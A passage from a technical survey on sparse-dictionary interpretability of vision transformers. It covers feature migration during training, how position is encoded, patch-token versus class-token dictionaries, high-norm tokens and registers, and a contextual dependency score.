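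### How features move during training

Features can move from one layer to another during training, which partly determines their order in the finished encoder. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked this movement in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They used a supervised ViT-Tiny, which has 12 layers and represents each token with 192 numbers. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data), saving copies along the way, and then trained a dictionary of 960 features on the class tokens of each layer in each copy.

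Features in different dictionaries don't automatically correspond, so the researchers matched them by using Spearman's rank correlation to compare how a feature ranked the same test images at two points in the network's history. They calculated the correlation in two ways and kept the higher score. The first applied the original dictionary to the tokens of the other layer or copy of the network, and the second searched that layer's own dictionary for the feature with the most similar ranking. For each epoch, they averaged the layers where the match was strong to get the feature's typical layer. A feature's drift is its typical layer at the end of its active period minus its typical layer at the start, and the researchers counted a feature as migrating if it moved by more than one layer.

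Features moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards earlier layers. Those present after the first epoch mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. The average shift was about 2.5 layers where migration was strongest. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, involving at most 4% of the features. The network apparently first detects a pattern in its middle layers and later learns to detect it in earlier ones. The deeper layers stabilized first, and the earlier layers never became as stable.

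The features also became more specific during training. The researchers called a feature class-specific if it activated less than half as strongly for its second-strongest ImageNet class as for its strongest. In a selection of layers, 70 of 825 active features (8%) met this test after the first epoch, 259 of 959 (27%) after epoch 100 and 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end. Qin and colleagues saw individual features of Sparse CLIP narrow in the same way. Järve and colleagues found no link between how specific a feature was and how it moved between layers.

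These results come from one small model and one training run, and the dictionaries cover only the class token. On average, only 32 of the 960 features are active on an image, so most of the activations ranked to match features are tied at zero, and the researchers acknowledge that ties can distort the correlation. A feature may also seem to vanish from a layer because that layer's dictionary didn't learn it.

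In one experiment on ImageNet, late features were spread over more classes than early ones (their label entropy was higher), which seems to contradict the usual progression. Järve and colleagues think the dictionaries were too small, because 960 entries can't include one for each of 1,000 classes. When they repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, the early layers had the higher entropy.

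## How do features record where something is in the image?

Attention doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, because its weights depend only on what the tokens contain and a weighted sum is the same in any order. Without extra information about position, a vision transformer would compute the same class token for a portrait and for that portrait with its 196 patches shuffled at random.

### Position embeddings

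The supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2 solve this with the learned position vectors that they add to the tokens before the first layer, also called position embeddings:

$$x_{r,c} = e_{r,c} + p_{r,c}$$

Here *e* holds the content of the patch at row *r* and column *c*, and *p* is the vector for that position. Two identical white patches in opposite corners therefore enter the network as different tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the learned position vectors form a pattern of rows and columns, although training never specified a grid.

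If each position vector is roughly the sum of a row part and a column part, a dictionary could record position with 196 entries, one per place, with one active on each patch. It could also use 28 entries, one for each of the 14 rows and 14 columns, with two active on each patch. The second option uses one more of the *k* active features but saves 168 entries, so row and column features should be common.

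### A score for position features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a score from work on language models to find positional features, those tied to a fixed place in the frame, automatically. The score is the mutual information between whether a feature fires and which patch it is on:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{pos=1}^{T}\left[ f_{pos}\log\frac{f_{pos}}{f} + (1-f_{pos})\log\frac{1-f_{pos}}{1-f}\right]$$

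*T* is the number of patches, *f*<sub>pos</sub> is how often the feature fires at one place, and *f* is how often it fires overall. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05.

Take a feature that always fires on the top row of a 14-by-14 grid and nowhere else. Its overall frequency *f* is 1/14. The 14 patches in the top row each contribute log 14 = 2.64, and the other 182 each contribute log(14/13) = 0.074. The average over all 196 patches is 0.189 + 0.069 = 0.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The same calculation gives these scores for other invented features:

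| Where the feature fires | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| always on one patch, never elsewhere | 0.03 |
| always on two patches, never elsewhere | 0.06 |
| on the top row in a quarter of pictures, never elsewhere | 0.05 |
| always on the top row, never elsewhere | 0.26 |
| always on the left half, never elsewhere | 0.69 |
| on 60% of patches in the top four rows, 5% elsewhere | 0.18 |

The score measures how well a patch's position predicts whether the feature fires. A feature that always fires at one patch position and nowhere else scores only 0.032, or 0.046 with base-2 logarithms, because it is inactive almost everywhere and there is little to predict. Both values are below the printed threshold, so the most precise position feature possible fails the test, while a much less precise one for the left half of the frame gets the highest possible score.

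The researchers nonetheless report detectors for specific patches. These features may also fire on a neighbouring patch or two, which would be enough to pass the threshold, or the code may differ from the printed formula. The researchers also say that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, because position detectors scored clearly higher than other features. If that gap extends below 0.03, the threshold could be lower. Dividing each feature's score by the maximum possible for a feature that fires equally often would also solve the problem, since every perfect detector would then score 1.

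The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Its numbers are roughly what a feature for sky might produce, and such a feature passes the test easily although it does not track position as such. To rule this out, a researcher has to move the content while keeping the positions fixed.

### Rows, columns and single patches

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes position detectors in the supervised ViT. In early layers, they tend to fire on particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers, their patterns are more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information from different places. The detectors' summed activations cover the whole grid, which the researchers take as a sign that the network keeps a complete representation of position. This is weak evidence, though, because one feature for the left half and another for the right half would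 also cover every patch. The researchers also show positional features from CLIP and DINOv2.

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), Mannes, Maturi and colleagues tested more directly whether such features distinguish patches. They studied four Base-size ViTs with learned position embeddings, including the supervised ViT but not CLIP or DINOv2. For each model, they trained a TopK dictionary of 3,840 features on the tokens entering the third layer. They measured how row-selective a feature is by dividing its average activation on its strongest row by its average over the whole grid. A feature confined to one row scores 14, and one spread evenly over two rows scores 7. For each of the 196 patch positions, they kept the most row-selective and the most column-selective feature.

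Many places shared the same features, so the search left only 20 distinct features in the supervised ViT and between 18 and 24 in the other models. In the supervised ViT, nine of the ten row features and nine of the ten column features each cover one or two neighbouring rows or columns, and together they tile the grid in order. When the researchers shuffled the contents of the patches but kept the position vectors in place, the bands did not move, whereas a feature for sky would have moved with the sky patches.

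Nine row bands and nine column bands make only 81 combinations, too few to identify 196 patches, so knowing which features are on gives only a coarse location. Differences in how strongly they fire could narrow it down. The researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read each patch's exact place from its token. Switching off all 20 features in the supervised ViT lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9%, while switching off 20 random features left it at 99.1%. But adding back the part of the token that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct raised accuracy to between 57% and 93%, depending on the model. The dictionary's features therefore miss much of the fine detail about position.

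The features that record row and column are largely separate. In the supervised ViT, switching off the row features reduced the variation in row number that a linear readout explained from 99% to 52%, and hardly changed the column readout. Switching off the column features lowered the column readout to 71% and did not affect the row readout.

The networks also rely on these features to recognise objects. Mannes and colleagues swapped the position features between patches, leaving the rest of each token unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.7 points when the new values came from the same place in another picture. It fell by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models with a classifier when they came from a different place in the same picture. In one case, scrambling the features changed the model's prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug, though the pixels were the same.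 Switching the features off lowered accuracy by less, 16 to 22 points, so wrong position information is more harmful than missing information.

### How position fades with depth

Whether late layers still hold exact positions depends heavily on how the model was trained. The table gives a probe's accuracy, in per cent, at identifying a patch's exact position from the tokens entering four of the layers (counted from zero). Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patch contents so the probe couldn't use the subject of the picture. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

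| Model | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 100.0 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| AugReg (supervised, with heavy data augmentation) | 99.9 | 93.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| SAM (supervised, with a different optimiser) | 100.0 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| DINO (DINOv2's predecessor, no labels) | 96.6 | 84.4 | 72.9 | 68.8 |

Training on labels doesn't reliably make a network discard positions, even though an object's label is the same anywhere in the image. Three of these models were trained on labels, and they end up at probe accuracies of 8%, 35% and 91%. Even the 8% model keeps some position information, because the probe would score about that if it could narrow a patch down to a group of twelve. This fits the diffuse detectors in the late layers of the supervised ViT.

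When the researchers switched off the position features at layer 2, exact position didn't return in any later layer. The network gets its position vectors only once, at the start, and has to carry the information forward.

### From the frame to the object

Position features can also feed features that describe an object's layout. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces a layer-3 feature in the supervised ViT that fires on the left side of objects. Two sharp position detectors in layer 0 feed a broader one in layer 1, which helps activate the object feature. The traced path also includes part of the layer-2 signal that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct, so some of the feature's input remains unexplained.

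The researchers conclude that position detectors supply spatial information that helps the model understand how objects are arranged. That is plausible, but a photograph of a centred object can't show whether a feature detects the left side of the object or the left side of the frame. If most training photographs put the object in the middle, the left side of the object is usually left of centre, so a left-of-frame detector is a simple clue to it. Moving the object towards the right edge, for example by shifting the crop, would show whether the feature follows the object.

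### Position features in DINOv2

In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could read a token's exact position from its vector up to about layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. The directions that the readout used for each position spread over many dimensions in early layers, but by the final layers they had shrunk to a two-dimensional sheet. The researchers compare this to a change from "place cells", which are neurons that each fire at one location, to a code with one axis for horizontal position and another for vertical.

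Fel and colleagues looked for position features in their dictionary by computing each feature's entropy over token positions, as other researchers do over class labels. Unlike the mutual-information score, this measure favours precise features. On DINOv2's 16-by-16 grid, a one-patch detector has an entropy of 0, a one-row detector log 16 = 2.77, a left-half detector 4.85, and a feature spread evenly over all patches 5.55. A search for low entropy therefore finds one-patch detectors first but could easily overlook a left-half detector.

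Most features had high entropy, so they can fire almost anywhere in the image. Some low-entropy features fire only on the left or only at the bottom. The researchers suggest that these could be remnants of the position embeddings, though biases in the training photographs or simple local geometry are also possible causes. Three other features, which mark the left, the right and the bottom, fire weakly across the entire dataset. Such features are poorly suited to a sparse dictionary, which assumes that each feature is rarely needed, because every picture has a left side. The dictionary allows only about eight active features per token, so a position feature that is nearly always on leaves fewer for everything else.

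None of the three features marks the top of the image, possibly because a weak "bottom" activation already places a patch near the top, so the dictionary doesn't need a separate entry. Fel and colleagues also give left and right as an example of features with nearly opposite directions, as one would expect if both lie along a single horizontal axis.

### Encoders without position embeddings

DINOv3 and many other recent encoders don't add position vectors to the tokens. They use rotary embeddings, which act inside attention. The weight between two tokens depends on the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. Before taking it, the network rotates pairs of numbers in each vector by an angle proportional to the token's row or column. For two tokens in rows *a* and *b*, this gives

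$$(R_{\theta a}\, q) \cdot (R_{\theta b}\, k) = q \cdot R_{\theta (b-a)}\, k$$

where *R* is a rotation and *θ* is the angle per row. The result depends only on *b* − *a*, the distance between the rows, and the network repeats the operation in every layer.

Mannes and colleagues found no row or column features in dictionaries of two models with rotary position embeddings. The highest selectivity was 3.4 in one model and 1.8 in DINOv3, compared with averages of 5.2 to 9.8 in the models with learned embeddings. These dictionaries are less trustworthy, because replacing one model's tokens with their reconstructions noticeably changed its spatial structure even before the researchers removed any feature. Editing the rotations gives better evidence. Without the row rotations, a probe could no longer read the row but still read the column nearly as well as before. When the researchers withheld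 all rotations from only the first six layers, later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure.

Rotations encode only the distances between patches, so a rotary model must get a patch's position in the frame some other way. It seems to use the image border. In tokens entering layer 4, probes identified the row or column of edge patches with 95% to 100% accuracy, but that of interior patches with only 14% to 56%. A dictionary trained on DINOv3 is therefore unlikely to have the tidy bands found in older models, and any features it has for position in the frame may concern the edges.

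### More active features in the centre

Joseph and colleagues found that patches near the centre of the image had more active features than patches near the edges in every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They used dictionaries trained on ImageNet with an L1 penalty. They suggest that the central patches hold more information.

The bias could come from how people frame photographs, from the model, or from both. People usually center their subject, so the central patches of an ImageNet picture are more likely to show a face or a machine, while the outer ones are more likely to show sky, wall or lawn, which take few features to describe. The framing explanation is plausible because the bias already appears in layer 0, when a token still mostly reflects its own patch.

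But CLIP also learned from photographs framed this way, and its position embeddings may have adapted to them. If the network gives central tokens longer vectors, more features will clear the threshold that the L1 penalty sets, even on a picture of a blank wall. An average over ordinary photographs can't separate this effect from how the photographs were framed. Shuffling the patches, as Mannes and colleagues did, would spread the content evenly over the grid, so any remaining bias would come from the model. Framing probably explains most of the bias, though its source is harder to identify in later layers, because by then attention has spread information about the subject well beyond the patches that show it.

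## How do patch-token dictionaries differ from class-token dictionaries?

The class token doesn't correspond to any patch, so a dictionary trained only on class tokens can indicate what a picture contains but not where. With a patch-token dictionary for a ViT-B/16, researchers can map a feature's 196 activations, one per patch, onto the picture.

The two kinds of dictionary also tend to contain different features. A class-token feature has to describe something about the whole photograph, as Fry's features for France and the 1950s do. A patch feature only has to describe one square and whatever attention has brought into it, so it can represent details such as snouts and whiskers. The division isn't strict, though, since the CLIP feature for Brazil that Stevens and colleagues found comes from a patch dictionary.

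Some encoders, such as SigLIP 2, have no class token. SigLIP 2 combines its patch tokens in a final attention step to get one vector per image, so a whole-image dictionary for it has to use that vector, as Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries did.

### Training on one kind of token or on all of them

Many dictionaries, including PatchSAE, are trained on all the tokens together. In practice these are mostly patch dictionaries, because the class token is only one of 197 tokens in a ViT-B/16, and Lim and colleagues averaged PatchSAE's training loss over tokens.

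*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) measures how much the choice of tokens matters. The paper is mainly about pruning (removing weights from a trained network), but an appendix compares dictionaries for the unpruned model, DeiT-III B/16, a supervised ViT trained on ImageNet. Each dictionary had 24,576 entries and used BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so *k* is the average number of features per token and some tokens can use more than others. All the dictionaries used tokens from the last block, block 11.

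| Tokens used for training | *k* | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| class tokens | 32 | 0.987 |
| class tokens | 128 | 0.993 |
| class tokens | 256 | 0.995 |
| patch tokens | 128 | 0.947 |
| all tokens | 128 | 0.948 |

With the same number of active features (*k*), the patch dictionary left 5.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.7% for the class-token dictionary. The class-token dictionary did better even with a quarter as many active features. Adding class tokens to the patch tokens changed almost nothing, as expected, since class tokens made up 0.5% of the data.

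A likely reason is that the class token in block 11 only has to let a linear classifier choose among 1,000 classes. Patch tokens vary in far more ways, since one patch of a dog can show an ear and another a collar. But the network doesn't use the patch tokens that leave the last block, so the variation that the dictionary fails to explain may not affect the model. Each percentage is also relative to the variance of its own kind of token, so the two don't measure the same amount of signal.

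### From patch activations to a map and a score

PatchSAE, which has 49,152 entries, is the clearest example of what a patch dictionary can show. Lim and colleagues proceed as follows for one photograph and one feature.

1. They run the photograph through CLIP and the encoder half of the dictionary, which gives the feature an activation *h*<sub>j</sub> on every patch *j*.
2. They multiply the pixels of each patch by its activation. Patches where the feature is inactive go black and those where it is strong stay visible, so the result looks like a soft cut-out of the part of the picture where the feature fires.
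3. They compare each activation with a small threshold τ and count the patches above it:

$$a = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(h_j > \tau)$$

This count is the feature's score for the whole image. Adding the counts across all images in a class or dataset gives the feature's score for that class or dataset. Lim and colleagues used the class scores to choose which features to switch off when testing whether classification depended on them.

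The maps are often easy to interpret. One feature is active on yellow flowers, and another on dogs with black, white and brown coats. On a patch showing a dog's nose, the active features include one whose top images are dogs' noses. The "hen" feature is active on the relevant regions of both hen pictures mentioned earlier.

The image-level score loses some of this detail, because a count depends mostly on area. Suppose a photograph of a dog activates three features, with invented numbers:

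| Feature | Patches | Activation on each | Count | Average over 196 patches | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nose | 3 | 4.0 | 3 | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| fur | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| grass | 110 | 0.3 | 110 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

Ranking by count puts grass first and the nose last, while ranking by highest activation reverses the order. Lim and colleagues use the count to list a picture's main features and the average to choose each feature's top images, and both measures favour large things. The highest activation is better for checking whether a picture contains a small detail.

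The maps are 14 by 14 grids of 16-pixel squares, so they can't outline an object smaller than one square. They also show where a feature is active, but in late layers its cause may be elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues give the example of a "Despair" feature that fired on bare floor.

### Drawing a map for a class-token feature

A class-token feature has only one activation per picture, so researchers have to trace it back to the patches before they can draw anything. Gu and colleagues do this with two dictionaries, one trained on class tokens from the last layer and one on patch tokens from the layer before. They start from the activation *y* of the class-token feature and calculate the gradient *g*<sub>p</sub> for each patch *p*, which gives the direction in which a small change to that patch would raise *y* fastest. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least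 80% of the total size of the gradients. Then they score every patch feature *k*:

$$\sigma_k = \sum_{p} \left| z_{p,k}\, (g_p \cdot w_k) \right|$$

Here *z*<sub>p,k</sub> is the feature's activation on the patch and *w*<sub>k</sub> is its direction. A patch feature scores high only if it is present in the picture and moving along its direction would change the class-token feature. The highest-scoring patch features form a short list of those that contribute to the class-token feature. Because the formula uses absolute values, the list can include patch features that lower *y* as well as raise it.

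Gu and colleagues then changed the selected patches along a weighted combination of these directions and generated a picture from the result. This method produced the 87.0% success rate for class-token features mentioned earlier. They found that the patch features behind one class-token feature can fire in different places and have different visual effects when changed separately, yet together produce a stable, coherent response. So a class-token feature may often be a combination of simpler patch features. However, a gradient describes what a small change would do, so it doesn't prove that the listed patch features activated the class-token feature in the original picture.

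### Active features per token

Joseph and colleagues used L1 dictionaries of the residual stream to count the active features on each kind of token in CLIP ViT-B/32. Patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features. The class token had few in the early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7. The patch counts also varied a lot within an image, partly because of the high-norm tokens.

Joseph and colleagues compared these numbers with those from dictionaries that others had published for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where a token had 20 to 50 active features on average. They estimate that CLIP's patch tokens activate 3 to 14 times as many features as GPT-2's tokens. In the early layers, the class token's count was closer to GPT-2's than to that of the patch tokens. The researchers conclude that images and text differ fundamentally in how densely a network represents them.

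That may be true, but L0 depends heavily on the sparsity penalty, and the two sets of dictionaries come from separate projects. Joseph and colleagues' results show this dependence in dictionaries trained on the MLP output of CLIP's first six layers, with penalties that differed by a factor of ten. The patch counts in the table are derived from the published totals for a whole image.

| Layer | Patch, strong penalty | Class token, strong penalty | Patch, weak penalty | Class token, weak penalty |
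|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 3 | 597 | 36 |
| 1 | 239 | 4 | 1,476 | 89 |
| 2 | 299 | 12 | 1,801 | 365 |
| 3 | 422 | 7 | 1,894 | 629 |
| 4 | 409 | 16 | 1,903 | 1,114 |
| 5 | 375 | 31 | 1,765 | 1,285 |

Changing the penalty alone multiplies the number of active features per patch by four to ten, about the size of the gap between CLIP and GPT-2. A fair comparison would train both sets of dictionaries to the same accuracy, for example by matching how much the reconstructions change each model's output. CLIP also may not need hundreds of features per patch, since Joseph and colleagues' TopK dictionaries captured most of the residual stream's variance with 64.

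In the table, the gap between token types also depends on the layer and the L1 penalty. In layer 0, a patch has about 17 times as many active features as the class token at either penalty, so that gap looks real. In layer 5, the ratio is 12 at the strong penalty but only 1.4 at the weak one. By then the class token seems to contain a lot of weak signal, which the strong penalty sets to zero. The change around layers 6 and 7 may therefore be more gradual than it appears, with features slowly growing until they pass the penalty's threshold. This is only a plausible reading, because these dictionaries cover only what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

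### Live class-token features in each block

L0 counts the features active on one token. To see how many distinct features a dictionary uses across the whole dataset, Zhang trained the same kind of dictionary, with 24,576 entries, on the class token after each of five DeiT-III blocks and measured the share of live (not dead) features.

| Block | Live features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 17 |
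| 5 | 0.15% | 37 |
| 7 | 0.79% | 194 |
| 9 | 11.3% | 2,780 |
| 11 | 14.1% | 3,470 |

The early dictionaries reconstruct their activations well. In block 3, an average of 16 active features explained 99.98% of the variance, and in block 5 an average of 31 explained 99.96%. But block 3 has only about 17 live features in total, so nearly all of them are active on nearly every picture. A hen and a school bus activate mostly the same features in different amounts, and the top images for such a feature are unlikely to show a clear subject.

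The early class token holds so little because it starts out identical for every image and can only differ through what attention adds to it. After a few layers, those additions apparently vary along a small number of directions, so a few dictionary entries are enough to describe them. Explained variance reflects the largest differences between images, however, and a small difference in the remaining 0.02% might matter in later layers. DeiT-III may also be an extreme case, since Järve and colleagues tracked features in the early class tokens of a much smaller ViT.

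Even in block 11, 86% of the features are dead. The share fell to 37% when Zhang trained the dictionary on all tokens, and Zhang describes the higher share as a limitation of training on the class token alone. The share also depends on the encoder. After two more epochs of ordinary training, the same network gave a class-token dictionary with 75.5% dead features, though that dictionary explained only 96.1% of the variance. The block 11 dictionary with 86% dead features has about 3,470 live ones, or roughly three and a half for each of the 1,000 classes. Daujotas had about 58 per class for CLIP's final embedding. His dictionary was nearly seven times larger, but much of the difference could come from CLIP's captions, which cover far more than ImageNet's labels.

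Class-token features in a classifier seem to be organised around its classes. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK dictionary on the class token of a ViT-B/16 that sorts pictures into the ImageNet classes. They defined each class's core features as the 5% with the highest average activation for that class. Different classes shared hardly any core features, though there was weak overlap between related classes such as breeds of cat.

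This claim is too strong. If a thousand classes each have a core set covering 5% of the dictionary, the average feature belongs to the core sets of 50 classes. Two random sets of that size would share only about 2.6% of their combined members, which would also look close to zero on a heatmap. Most pairs of classes would therefore have a low overlap even if the core features had nothing to do with the classes.

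Oh and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They took wildlife photographs that the network had misclassified as plant pots and looked at the 20 strongest core features for "plant pot". These features were clearly active, though less so than on real plant pots, while the core features for "rose hip" were almost inactive. This is good evidence that some features follow the predicted class. That is unsurprising, because the classifier makes its prediction from the same token.

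### Cleaner maps from CLIP's patches

CLIP's patch tokens are weak at showing where things are in an image. Training shapes them only through their effect on the class token, and nothing requires information to stay in the token for the patch it describes.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (*CFM*, 2026) tried to improve the patch vectors before training a dictionary on them. They started from the "value vectors" in CLIP's last attention layer, which hold the information each patch can pass to the class token. Comparing these vectors with CLIP's text vectors gives each patch a label, but the labels are noisy. A patch on a dog's flank might be labelled "sofa" while its neighbours are labelled "dog".

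To reduce the noise, they used an existing method, CLIP-DINOiser. It averages each patch's vector with those of other patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, represents similarly. If twenty similar patches are labelled "dog" and one "sofa", the average will be close to "dog". A small layer learns to predict DINO's similarities, so DINO doesn't have to run on every new picture.

Segmentation scores indicate how noisy the unsmoothed value vectors were. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the unsmoothed vectors scored 27.1% and the smoothed ones 41.4%. Wittenmayer and colleagues then trained a Matryoshka dictionary on the smoothed vectors, with 8,192 entries and about 12 active features per patch. Its reconstructions scored 41.3%, so those few features kept nearly all the information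 that this task needs. Smoothing probably makes this easier by removing much of the variation between neighbouring patches.

The researchers also compared the regions where each feature is active with parts that people had outlined by hand. The overlap with the best-matching part was 44.3% on a dataset of object parts and 44.5% on one that includes surfaces such as grass and sky. Consistency scores, which measure whether a feature stays on the same part across images, were much lower, at 15.3% and 13.1%. A low score can be appropriate, since a feature for a colour or a texture should move between parts. CFM did better than PatchSAE on every measure.

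In a study of about 1,000 features, with five paid raters per feature, raters judged more than half of the features mostly or completely consistent. The study rated only CFM's features, so it doesn't show how much the smoothing helped. The smoothing also means that the boundaries in CFM's maps come partly from DINO, so a neat outline around a sailboat doesn't show that CLIP itself separates the boat from the water.

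Patch activations also make it possible to look for relationships between features. Wittenmayer and colleagues calculated how often feature *i* is active on the patches where feature *j* is active, giving more weight to patches where *j* is strong:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\, i,j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\, j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

*A*<sub>jp</sub> is the activation of feature *j* on patch *p*, and *C*<sub>ij</sub> is feature *i*'s score as a parent of *j*. Feature *i* counts as a parent if this score is above a threshold. Suppose "turtle" is active on 40 patches and "turtle shell" on 20 of those, all at equal strength. "Turtle" scores 1 as a parent of "turtle shell" because it is active on every shell patch, and "turtle shell" scores 0.5 as a parent of "turtle" because it is active on half of the turtle patches.

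With one activation per image, the same calculation would produce false parents. Most photographs of cows also show a field, so "field" would look like a parent of "cow". On patches, the two are mostly active in different places, so the link disappears. For pairs of features that were consistent and related, a language model's judgments from the top images matched the direction of the link in 79.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

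## Why do some patch features describe the whole image?

Some patch features describe the whole image because they fire on high-norm tokens. These tokens usually sit in plain background but mostly hold information about the whole picture, so a patch map of such a feature can highlight empty sky or wall and make the feature look as if it describes the background.

### High-norm tokens and registers

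Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens while investigating why LOST worked well with the original DINO but poorly with DINOv2, an otherwise strong model. LOST uses a network's patch features to find objects without labels. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in the background, where the token vectors were unusually long. In the largest DINOv2, most patch tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37% were longer than 150. These long tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They tended to appear on patches that looked almost the same as their neighbours.

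To find out what these tokens hold, the researchers trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

When the token for a patch of empty sky contains information about which aircraft is in the picture, attention must have brought that information from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to recognise patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

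The researchers then gave the network extra tokens for this job, called registers. Registers have learned starting values, belong to no patch, and are discarded at the end of the network. One register was enough to remove the bright spots, though the researchers used four. With registers, LOST's success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP.

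Model size doesn't fully determine which networks have high-norm tokens. Among six sizes of DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest, but they also found them in Base-size versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT III. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of the original findings in a reproduction study, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, and also found high-norm tokens in a small DeiT III. They warn that a patch can attract a lot of attention without having a high norm, as happens in the Large DINOv2. Attention maps are therefore unreliable for finding high-norm tokens.

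### Where the long vectors come from

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6, which fire strongly at exactly the positions where those tokens appear. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else, the high-norm token appeared at the chosen patch. They could also place several high-norm tokens at once, arranged in the shape of a heart.

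They could also move the long vector out of the image patches and into an extra token added to the trained network. In a Large DINOv2, a classifier trained on this token alone reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as one trained on the original long tokens. A classifier trained on a token from the middle of the picture reached 73.3%. But when they switched the neurons off in OpenCLIP without moving the activation, its accuracy at matching pictures to ImageNet class names dropped by about 20%. The network evidently depends on having a long token, but the token's location makes little difference.

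One explanation for why training produces these tokens starts from the rule that a token's attention weights must add up to one. Even when a token has nothing useful to collect, its weight has to go somewhere, and a token that attracts such weight from many others is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the effect in language models, where sinks act as a constant by adding nearly the same vector to every token on every input. When researchers gave GPT-2 an explicit learned constant inside its attention step, the extreme activations disappeared.

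Jiang and colleagues report something similar for vision, where a bias term in the attention step can replace the high-norm token. But a constant can't distinguish two types of aircraft, so it can't explain everything Darcet and colleagues found. A high-norm token may have a large fixed part that attracts attention and a smaller part that varies with the image. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a sink in vision transformers only by the share of attention it receives, and leaves open whether it suppresses information or passes it on.

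Shi, Yu and Yang (*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, 2026) argue that the long vectors are a symptom of a broader problem. They compared each patch token with the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside the hand-drawn box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a supervised ViT and 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet. Adding registers removed the ViT's long vectors, but the figure barely changed, at 41.5%. So background patches can represent the whole image even when their vectors have normal lengths.

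They call this "lazy aggregation". The training signal covers only the whole image, most patches are background, and attention connects every patch to every other, so the model can easily lower the loss by spreading the object's information over the background. To test this, they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT. The most similar patch then fell inside the box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Window attention also makes the network worse in general, so the test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the underlying cause an open question.

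Even when a network has registers, a dictionary's patch features can depend on the rest of the picture. For example, Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features, which fire around an animal but not on it, in a DINOv2 with four registers.

### The Contextual Dependency Score

The top images for a "dog" feature don't show whether it responds to the whole animal or just to fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) proposed a score for this difference, which they call information scope. They started from the observation that high-norm tokens move when the image crop shifts slightly. After a one-patch shift, the class token's attention to high-norm tokens in CLIP ViT-B/16 moved by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to the other patches. In a Base-size DINOv2, the figures were 7.0 and 0.6.

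The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) applies the same test to a single feature. For CLIP ViT-B/16, it works as follows.

1. Ro and colleagues take the five ImageNet validation pictures that activate the feature most.
2. They resize each picture to 240 by 240 pixels, or 15 by 15 patches, and cut out two crops of 14 by 14 patches, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 13 × 13 = 169 patches with identical pixels. Each shared patch sits one row higher and one column further left in the second crop, so it gets a different position vector. The patches along the edges also differ.
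3. They run both crops through CLIP and the dictionary and record the feature's activation on the shared patches, which gives two maps of the same piece of the picture.
4. They divide each map by its sum and calculate the earth mover's distance between the two. This treats the activation as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance in patches.
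5. They divide the distance by 13√2 = 18.4, the diagonal of the shared grid, so that encoders with different grids are comparable, and average over the five pictures.

In symbols, for a grid of *p* by *p* patches and a shift of *s* patches:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5\,(p-s)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\!\left(M^{(m)}_{j,1},\, M^{(m)}_{j,2}\right)$$

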